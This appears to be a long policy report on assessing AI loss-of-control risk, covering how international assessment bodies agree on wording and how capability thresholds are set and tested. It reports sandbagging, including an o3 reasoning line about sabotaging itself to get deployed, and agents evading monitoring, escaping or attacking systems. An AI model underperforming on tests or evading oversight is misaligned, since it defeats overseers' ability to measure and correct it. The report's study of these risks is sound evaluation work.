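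People worried about loss of control would be most reassured if misaligned behaviour fell as models became more capable, in realistic tests that the models could not tell from real use. Repeated drills in which developers quickly found and stopped agents that were trying to evade them would also help. If several generations of models passed, those people should lower their estimates of the risk, and it would be fairer if they said in advance by how much.

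Better experiments can provide only some of the evidence. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. For the most dangerous abilities this may be unavoidable, because no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could survive there. Much of the evidence will have to come from real incidents, but the worst ones might go undetected or be impossible to recover from, so it is important to learn as much as possible from those that people do catch. OpenAI could start by letting outside investigators examine what happened in May and June.

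## How assessment bodies settle their wording

Experts who disagree about loss of control still have to publish a single text about it. For the International AI Safety Report, a chair and a group of independent writers decide the final wording. The 40 members of the UN Panel agree on their wording among themselves. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summary line by line. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN Panel with the IPCC, although the two give governments very different powers.

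### The Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, as chair, decides who writes the Safety Report. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, a secretariat advises him on that choice, collects comments on the drafts and coordinates the changes. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which provides many of the comments. Panel members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the membership page of the *International AI Safety Report*.

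Twenty-nine nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its expert writers had full discretion over the content, so no adviser could block a sentence.

An adviser who still objects can put the objection on record. In the interim report of May 2024, for example, Ireland's representative complained that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Disagreements among scientists appear in the main text instead, as those about loss of control did in that report.

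Pouget and colleagues write that the UK established these rules unilaterally, while the UK government (2025) says that the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on them. Both could be true if the advisers accepted rules that the UK had drafted.

### The UN Panel

According to the United Nations, its Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and after that governments had no formal role in drafting or approving the text.

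UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records how Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, described the process to the General Assembly in June. The members divided into seven working groups. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the content. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent decisions about the text. Three United Nations University staff helped draft and edit the text, but they answered to the Panel on the content.

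When the members met in Madrid in April, they discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that everyone would have time to read the finished text and then either sign off on it or refuse. If anyone refused, they would still publish the report and state the refusal at the end, but nobody refused.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as "a broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This rule is sensible for a document that covers subjects from crop yields to cyberattacks. But because the final decision covers the whole report, a member who objects to only one sentence must either sign anyway or reject all of it. Most would sign, and readers would never learn of the objection.

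In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the Panel for smoothing over disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. They want it to publish how it handles minority views and how many members must agree before it calls something a consensus. Bengio told the General Assembly only that the Panel sometimes wrote about things on which there was "a sufficient majority", which could mean 21 members or 35. When the British delegate asked in June whether the Panel would publish its methodology, the co-chairs described how the members worked together but did not answer the question.

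### The IPCC

Working groups of IPCC scientists write a long report, based mostly on peer-reviewed research, and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 governments then go through the summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues say the whole process takes five to seven years.

The scientists attend the IPCC's approval session and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments decide by consensus, so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others offer it a concession. A government that still disagrees can ask the IPCC to record its view.

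IPCC authors also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. These terms make some kinds of political editing easier to spot. A reader comparing two drafts will notice a change from "high confidence" to "medium confidence", but could easily miss one from "will" to "could".

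### One sentence under three procedures

Suppose a scientist drafts this sentence: "AI agents will probably escape human control within ten years, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it." Experts disagree about the forecast in the first half, but far more of them would accept the second half, which describes the methods available today.

In the Safety Report, one government's adviser might call a draft sentence alarmist while another asks for something stronger. The writers might then recheck the evidence, decide it does not support the draft's "probably", and print, "Experts disagree about whether AI agents will escape human control, and no reliable method of preventing it exists." They could also keep the original sentence, regardless of the advisers' views.

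In the UN Panel, the working group on security circulates the sentence, and an economist from another group points out that no study supports the date. The members drop the forecast and keep the rest, and the scientist who believes the forecast still signs. The Panel's actual *Preliminary Report* contains a sentence very similar to the remaining text: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."

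Under the IPCC's procedure, the long report would include both halves, with low confidence in the forecast and high confidence in the lack of reliable methods. At the approval session, a government with a large AI industry might object to the word "escape", and another might complain that the sentence leaves out the benefits of AI. The delegates might then settle on "Maintaining human control over AI agents presents both challenges and opportunities (high confidence)." The scientists would have no grounds to reject this wording, because it doesn't contradict anything they wrote, but a minister would learn almost nothing from it.

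The UN Panel's version drops the forecast because the evidence for it was weak, and scientific review is meant to remove such claims. In the last example, the delegates removed a claim that the evidence supported. Only the second kind of change waters down an assessment, and an outsider can distinguish the two only by seeing the earlier draft or the reasons for the change.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC summary |
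|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Writers chosen by the chair | The 40 members, with some staff support | Appointed scientists |
| Who comments | Government nominees, companies, civil society | The other members | Outside experts and governments |
| Who can block a sentence | The chair and writers | Enough of the members, though the number is unpublished | In practice, any determined government |
| Where dissent appears | In the text, or in an adviser's note | At the end, if a member refuses to sign | On the record, if a government asks |
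| Time needed | About a year | About four months for the first report | Five to seven years |

The IPCC's pace would be a serious problem for assessing AI. At the slowest rate the UN Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. If that continued, systems at the end of a five-year assessment could complete tasks about 380 times as long as systems at the start could.

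The two AI assessments are faster, but neither is completely independent of governments. The UK still provides the Safety Report's secretariat while the participating countries look for a permanent home for it. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution allows governments to reconsider the UN Panel's terms of reference in a review starting in 2027. Governments cannot edit what the Panel writes about loss of control, but they could change or close the Panel if they disliked enough of its work.

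### Which governments support the two bodies

The United States backed the first full edition of the Safety Report but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter by equitablefutures that strongly criticises the decision and says Bengio confirmed it. The refusal could not change the text, because governments have no power to approve it. But the US government has more influence than any other over the companies the report is about, and its refusal gives it an easy excuse to ignore the findings. Bengio nevertheless told Harry Booth of TIME that the debate about AI risk had become "much more mature" since governments commissioned the first report.

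The American position on the UN Panel also hardened. In August 2025, the United States let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote. It could have demanded one, as it did for an unrelated text at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later, it demanded a vote on appointing the members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. Euronews (2026) reports that Russia, China and European countries allied with the United States all voted in favour.

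The American delegate called the Panel, which has two Americans among its 40 members, "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" advanced technologies. The Panel has no power to regulate, though its findings could encourage governments to do so.

Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

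The governments that support the Panel want different things from it. The EU has mostly stressed independence, and in June it asked how the Panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in its report. In February, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". In June, it said it hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable".

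The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, also asked for concrete recommendations. India endorsed the bloc's statement, but in the same speech it warned the Panel against "policy prescription" and asked it to give the benefits of AI as much attention as the risks. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

Countries that voted for the Panel were therefore not endorsing any particular view of AI risk. Many developing countries support it mainly because they hope it will help them get computing power, data and training. But interest in loss of control over AI extends beyond rich Western countries. Russia's delegate asked what steps would ensure human oversight of AI, and mentioned systems that help build their own successors.

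### Does consensus water down findings?

The members of the UN Panel felt pressure to compromise even without governments present. Ressa told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost" and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The Panel's jointly agreed summary is milder than Bengio's own words, though still hardly reassuring, and the difference gives some idea of what is lost in agreeing on a text. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he says that science cannot rule out "catastrophic harm" from AI as it becomes more capable, whether a system acts on its own or a malicious person uses it. The summary also warns of "catastrophic outcomes", but its example is people using AI maliciously. It then discusses AI systems that violate their instructions without calling the possible results catastrophic.

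Tucker and colleagues regard this moderation as a defect, but *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, praises the panel's members for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly.

The IPCC has a longer record, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused it of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. There is evidence that governments have removed inconvenient material. At an approval session in Berlin in 2014, they took out figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income, because some governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in climate negotiations. The science had not changed, and the figures stayed in the long report, where few ministers were likely to see them.

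At the IPCC's 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a draft that described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. The delegates eventually agreed on "discernible", which means only that scientists can detect the influence, not that it is large. The weaker word was easier to defend with the evidence of the time, and the sentence became one of the most influential the IPCC has published. In 2021, governments approved the statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal".

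Government approval weakens findings more when the evidence is incomplete, because a delegate can always find a reason to prefer the weaker word. It does not prevent strong findings when the evidence is overwhelming. The IPCC took 26 years to move from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal". Evidence on loss of control over AI is still incomplete, and a similar wait would make an AI assessment useless.

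The usual argument for government approval is that governments ignore findings they had no part in approving. The American attitude to the Safety Report fits this, but approval does not guarantee support. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

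A report can also be influential without international approval. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it even though governments elsewhere had not approved it.

These cases suggest that the drawbacks of line-by-line approval outweigh its benefits for findings about loss of control. It takes years and encourages vague wording, and governments can still disown the result. The case for involving governments earlier, when experts choose which questions to answer, is stronger. Pouget and colleagues describe IPBES, a UN-linked body on biodiversity in which member states help set the scope of each assessment and later approve the summary in less detail than IPCC governments do. Governments that had asked for a chapter on loss of control would find it harder to dismiss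 the chapter as someone else's concern.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Pouget and colleagues think that no single body can be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once. In 2024, before the UN Panel existed, they proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a narrower one, on the risks of the most advanced AI, at least once a year.

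They advised against a purely scientific process at the UN because they thought it would weaken the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. They also considered the model used by the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee.

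The UN chose a scientific process anyway, so scientists now control both of the world's AI assessments, and governments have approved neither. This is reasonable given how fast AI is changing, but it means that nobody is testing government approval, the half of the proposal meant to win governments over.

They suggested formal agreements and shared advisers, but also wanted the two reports to stay somewhat separate, warning that some countries might reject the UN's work if it relied too heavily on one outside source. In practice, Bengio leads or co-leads both bodies, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the Safety Report's summary of the risks.

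A permanent host would make the specialist report more independent of the UK, but Pouget and colleagues found no ideal candidate. The network of government AI safety institutes has the expertise but includes few countries. The OECD has long experience of producing annual technical reports, but most of its members are wealthy countries and China is not a member. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, is more independent of governments but often has to raise money project by project.

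The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offers a compromise between approval by governments and full independence. An advisory council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members voted to do so. It would try to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, and notes would record dissenting opinions.

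Unlike in the IPCC, no single country on a council of 30 could block a sentence. But 20 members could rewrite a sound finding they disliked, and 11 could stop the entire report. The proposal would be safer if the scientists could publish their original sentence next to any amended one.

These proposals concern who controls the text. In The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs asks who should collect and analyse the data behind it, and describes four arrangements the UN already uses for other risks.

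| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Scope | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | Global | IPCC |
| UN | UN | National | Monitoring of food insecurity |
| Governments | Governments, then the UN combines the results | National and global | Reporting on epidemic risks to the World Health Organization |
| UN | Governments | National and global | World Bank's open climate data |

Global analysis applies the same method to every country but can miss local problems. One proposal for national analysis by the UN is that observatories run by the OECD or UNESCO could do much of the work. Publishing the data would let governments and researchers do their own analyses.

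Governments know their own hospitals, laws and languages better than the UN does, and are more likely to trust figures they produced themselves. But Fournier-Tombs warns that national reports may vary in quality or arrive late. A government may also prefer not to report its own failures.

National reporting would also make vague definitions much more harmful. Suppose two countries each have 50 incidents in which an AI agent ignores an instruction and its operators switch it off within an hour. One country counts all 50 as loss of control. The other counts only cases where control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, and reports none. The UN could add the figures together, but they would differ only because of the wording, so the total would not help anyone decide which country needed stronger safeguards.

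## How a capability threshold is set and tested

Developers and governments use thresholds to determine when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, which an agreed description of the danger does not specify. They set the thresholds in advance so that they are not debating acceptable risk for the first time when a product is ready to launch. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as signs that a model's risks "warrant deeper inspection" and sometimes stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily keep a model off the market.

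Nobody has shown convincingly where the thresholds should be. Schuett, Choi and colleagues questioned 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

### Computation, capability and risk

A threshold can apply to the computation that goes into a model, to what the model can do, or to the harm that might result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three. An OECD.AI article with the same title, about the 2025 AI Action Summit, warns that the terms for these thresholds have no universally accepted definitions. Some people include the required safeguards in a "capability threshold", and others mean only the ability.

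A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which special duties apply to a model. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts from the number of chips and how long they will run, and a regulator can check the estimate without testing the model. But computation is a crude guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. A small model can also be dangerous in one field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that systems trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous abilities despite scoring poorly on general tests.

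A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released. It is closer to what people are worried about, but no one can check it until there is a model to test.

A risk threshold is the highest level of risk, after safeguards, that a decision-maker will accept. It might limit how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. This kind of threshold is the most direct of the three and the hardest to check.

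| Threshold | What it measures | When people can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used in training | Before and during training | Misses small specialised models and gains made after training |
| Capability | What a model can do | Once there is a model to test | Tests can miss an ability, or measure one that does little harm |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | At any time, but only as an estimate | The estimate can be badly wrong without anyone noticing |

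Compute thresholds are most useful for deciding which models to test. They are much less useful after testing, because the test results are better evidence of what to do with a model.

### Why risk thresholds should stay in the background

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They also think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct part if risk estimates become more reliable.

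One objection is that a risk estimate too unreliable to decide whether to release a model also seems too unreliable to set the threshold for that decision, because errors in the estimate would carry over into the threshold.

Risk is better estimated when the capability threshold is being set than just before a model is launched. Outsiders can spend months criticising an early estimate before any model is waiting for approval, and the people setting the threshold can leave a margin for error. A company that estimates the risk in the week before a launch has less time and a strong financial reason to prefer a low number. Starting from a risk threshold also makes the capability threshold easier to challenge, because anyone who thinks it is too strict has to say which assumption is wrong.

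*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers often use capabilities as a stand-in for risk without first stating the likelihood and severity of harm. One developer did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its own definition of severe harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Without that link, a reader cannot tell whether the thresholds are too strict or too lax.

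### From a scenario to a number

To derive a capability threshold, experts start with a threat scenario, which specifies the attackers, their goal and their potential victims. In an invented scenario, 50 small groups a year try to make and release a pathogen. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. A new AI model would raise each group's chance to 0.4%.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for this kind of problem:

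expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Without the model, the expected toll is 50 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 500 deaths a year. With the model, it is 50 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 2,000, so the model adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

Suppose the government will tolerate 100 additional deaths a year. Each percentage-point increase in the chance of success adds 5,000 expected deaths a year (50 × 0.01 × 10,000), so the chance can rise by at most 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.12%. The new model raises it by 0.3 percentage points, 15 times the tolerated increase.

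The calculation is easy, but the experiment would need too many participants to be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 430,000 people using the model and as many again without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. Even to detect the full rise to 0.4%, researchers would need over 4,000 people in each group.

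This is a large part of why developers word their thresholds qualitatively. They promise to act if a model gives novices "meaningful" or "significant" help with a weapon, because they could never show that a model had passed a threshold of 0.02 percentage points. But two honest people can look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

Tests of ability also miss any rise in the number of attempts. Ten more groups, each with the old 0.1% chance, would add 100 expected deaths and use up the entire tolerance.

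### Breaking the attack into stages

An attack usually has several stages, and all of them must succeed. The chance of overall success is then the chance of the first stage, times the chance of the second once the first has succeeded, and so on. These invented figures give the same totals as before:

| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 100% |
| Getting materials | 10% | 10% |
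| Laboratory work | 20% | 40% |
| Preparing the pathogen | 20% | 20% |
| Releasing it | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Testing each stage of an attack separately is much easier than testing the whole attack. The tolerance allows the overall chance of success to rise by a fifth. If AI helped only with laboratory work, success at that stage could rise from 20% to 24%, and researchers could detect that with about 1,700 people in each group instead of 430,000. That would still be a very large trial, but a conceivable one.

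The table also shows which abilities to worry about. Planning already succeeds half the time, so perfect help with it can only double the overall chance of success. Getting materials succeeds one time in ten, so perfect help there would multiply the overall chance by ten. Anterola and colleagues argue that existing biological tests concentrate on the wrong stages of an attack. Models already score near the maximum on some planning tests, while tests of the later, more physical stages are scarce.

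A weakness of this method is that it needs a believable figure for every stage. If attackers can get materials by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance for that stage is 19%, and the overall risk is nearly twice what the table suggests. Experts on cyberattacks can check their figures against breach reports and records of known software flaws, but experts on biological attacks have almost nothing to check theirs against, because there have been hardly any sophisticated biological attacks in modern times.

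For this reason, Anterola and colleagues decided they could not yet set a quantitative threshold for biology. They describe what such a threshold would look like and say it needs estimates of how much AI helps at the difficult stages, which nobody has published. This is more useful than an invented number because researchers can see from it what to measure.

### From the ability to the safeguard

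Once experts know which ability matters, they need tasks that test it. Anterola and colleagues, following earlier work on risk modelling, look for tests that are hard enough to separate the best models, checked by independent groups, and directly relevant to the risk. In the example, testers might measure how well novices complete harmless laboratory procedures with the model's help.

The developer then sets an alert level somewhat below the dangerous level. This safety margin allows for abilities that the testers failed to bring out and for improvements before the next test. Suppose a dangerous hacking job takes a skilled person 30 hours, and a developer tests its systems every six months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the fastest rate in the study that the UN Panel cites, that length will grow almost threefold between tests. The developer should then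 set the alert at tasks that take a skilled person about 10 hours. Bengio and colleagues report that developers differ in how large a margin they leave.

The model is then evaluated, and if it reaches the alert level, it gets closer examination or stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call promises to respond this way "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

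Finally, someone has to judge the risk that remains. In the example, the safeguards must prevent 1,400 of the 1,500 additional deaths, or about 93%. A filter that prevented only 90% of them would leave 150 deaths a year, which is over the limit.

Anterola and colleagues make a similar calculation for cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, developers would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The dollar figures are only illustrative, because many of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the figures count no benefit from defenders using AI. But the calculation shows that a capability threshold cannot settle a release decision alone, since the same model might be acceptable inside a company but not on the open internet.

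### How much ability the testers bring out

A test measures what a model did under particular conditions, and a criminal may get better performance from the same model under different ones. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and if they do it badly, they can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

A capability threshold is hard to interpret unless it specifies how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process during the test. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more.

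What a model can do also depends on its tools and on whether it works with other agents. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold, but a customer could then exceed it by running several copies together.

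Testers can deal with part of this by fixing the budget and tools in advance, as Anterola and colleagues propose for the network attack. This makes results comparable between companies, but attackers can exceed the budget. It would make sense to run a standard test for comparison and a second with the best available methods, and to base the safeguards on the second.

### Ten attempts are not many

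No model completed the whole network attack before 2026, but two models released in April of that year did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Both averaged 22 steps, so they would rank equally under a threshold based on average progress, but might not under one based on complete attacks. With so few attempts, even the difference between 2 and 6 complete attacks could be due to chance.

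Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate is distinguishable from zero. They want to judge this using a confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the data, so that one lucky attempt does not decide the result. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, that range is about 3% to 56%.

Their rule does not prevent a single lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, because the method they chose puts the bottom of the range above zero whenever there is at least one success. This is not necessarily a bad rule, since a model that breaks into a defended network once can probably do it again, but it should be called a one-success rule.

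The bigger worry is that a capable model may fail every attempt through bad luck. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. At 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, and testers would need 59 to rule out a rate of 5%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%.

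Studies with people have the same difficulty. In Anthropic's trials with experts, one model raised scores on a biology task to 1.82 times the level without it, and a later model raised them to 1.97 times, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A decision that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is therefore close to arbitrary.

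### Tests that wear out

A threshold is useful only while its test can distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models all score near the maximum.

Scores on difficult AI tests now rise very quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Models can also do well because the answers were in their training data, so testers increasingly keep questions private.

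Neither of those tests measures danger, but tests of dangerous capabilities are also becoming less useful for setting thresholds. Models score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a basis for a threshold. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. That test is not saturated, but expert-level performance is no longer a useful threshold, because models have passed it and the feared attacks have not followed.

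If a developer replaces a test that has become too easy with a harder one, nobody can easily tell whether the threshold has stayed the same. Developers could run both tests on the same models for a while, as scientists do when they replace an old thermometer with a new one.

### Tests that the model recognises

Most AI tests reward a high score, but on a test for a dangerous capability, a low score allows the model to be released without restrictions.

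Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" in its reasoning. The experiments show that a model can score low either because it lacks a capability or because it is deliberately underperforming, but they do not show how often sandbagging happens in real safety tests.

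Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The UN Panel also describes training a detector on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists as a research priority evaluations that work even when a model can recognise them, so current tests may not do this yet.

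Honest results can also mislead, because people use models in ways that testers did not try. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining tests of ability with studies of what attackers are doing and how much damage they could cause. All the evidence would then be less likely to be wrong in the same direction, although the tests themselves would be no more accurate.

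### "Reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

When the evidence is this uncertain, a test can show that a model has reached the threshold, show that it has not, or be inconclusive.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that the models made novices 1.4 times as successful at a typical laboratory task, with a plausible range that went up to 2.62 times. This result would leave open whether the models had reached a threshold set at a doubling of novices' success, but would rule out that they had reached one set at a tripling.

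In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its biological threshold but said it did "not have definitive evidence" of this. So news reports that a model "reached" a danger level can overstate what the developer found.

It is often right to act without definitive evidence. Suppose that the model in the example adds 1,500 deaths a year if it is dangerous and none if it is not, and that effective safeguards would slow medical research, causing 20 deaths a year. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 20 in 1,500, or about 1.3%. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would wait far too long.

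False alarms still do harm. A vaccine researcher may lose access to a useful model, and a small company may have to pay for tests it did not need. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that people differ in how willing they are to accept unnecessary scrutiny or missed dangers. A company loses money from a false alarm, while strangers bear most of the harm from a missed danger, so it would be unwise to let the company alone decide how to balance the two.

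The label "cannot be ruled out" also becomes less informative as it is applied to more models. If tests are too weak to show that any new model falls below the threshold, every new model gets the same label, including those well past it. A developer that has already applied the safeguards has little reason to pay for a better test. An assessment body could report models shown to have crossed the threshold separately from those that might have, and state what evidence would settle the uncertain cases.

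### Why loss of control is harder

In a misuse scenario, the attacker already intends harm, so experts can set a threshold largely by asking how much a model would help the attacker. To set one for loss of control, they also need to know whether the system would act against the people overseeing it, and whether the conditions it operates in would make that possible. A model with a given set of abilities could be safe or dangerous depending on these two factors.

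Propensity is hard to measure because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose an AI agent tries to disable its monitoring in one task out of 100,000. Testers who watched 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. To rule out a rate that low, testers would need to see roughly 300,000 tasks without an incident, and the result would mean little if the agent could detect that it was being tested.

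The setting in which a model runs can change after it is tested. A developer might evaluate a model as a chatbot, and a customer might later give it the passwords to a cloud computing account. Capability thresholds apply to the model, but for loss of control it would make more sense to apply them to a combination of abilities and permissions. For example, a model that can copy itself to other computers might be acceptable only without internet access.

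Experts also disagree about which abilities would be enough. Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to assess when a model would be so likely to undermine control that mandatory safeguards would be justified. Even if experts agreed on a threshold, they might not know when a model had reached it, because abilities can combine in ways that nobody understands well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July shared information on a message board, so a test of one agent working alone could have missed what they could do together.

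Testers could simplify the problem by assuming the worst about propensity. They would treat the model as if it were trying to escape and test whether it could get past the safeguards. This makes loss of control more like misuse, with the model as the attacker, and testers don't have to prove that the model is well behaved. But it could also lead to expensive restrictions on models that would never have caused trouble. Those restrictions are probably justified for agents with access to power grids or to the systems that train other AI models, but they are not justified for a chatbot that recommends films.

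Anterola and colleagues think AI systems that automate AI research could make loss of control more likely. They found no workable way to estimate the harm, because nothing like it has happened before, so they propose a threshold based on speed. A model would cross it by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. Outsiders could check this more easily than a model's intentions, but by the time a model crossed the threshold, developers would already have made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress.

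## The thresholds that AI developers and laws use now

AI developers word most of their thresholds qualitatively, so the same model can exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Laws contain more numbers, though mainly for things that are easy to count, like computing operations, deaths and dollars.

### The developers' frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its most capable models and responding to dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, more companies promised to publish their own.

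OpenAI sets thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

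Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. On 2 December, it still listed the July version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as current (Anthropic, 2026). The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices making known weapons. Critical: an expert could make a highly dangerous new one, or the model could do all the engineering itself | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher: the model replaces the rare specialists needed to make a new weapon | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
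| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
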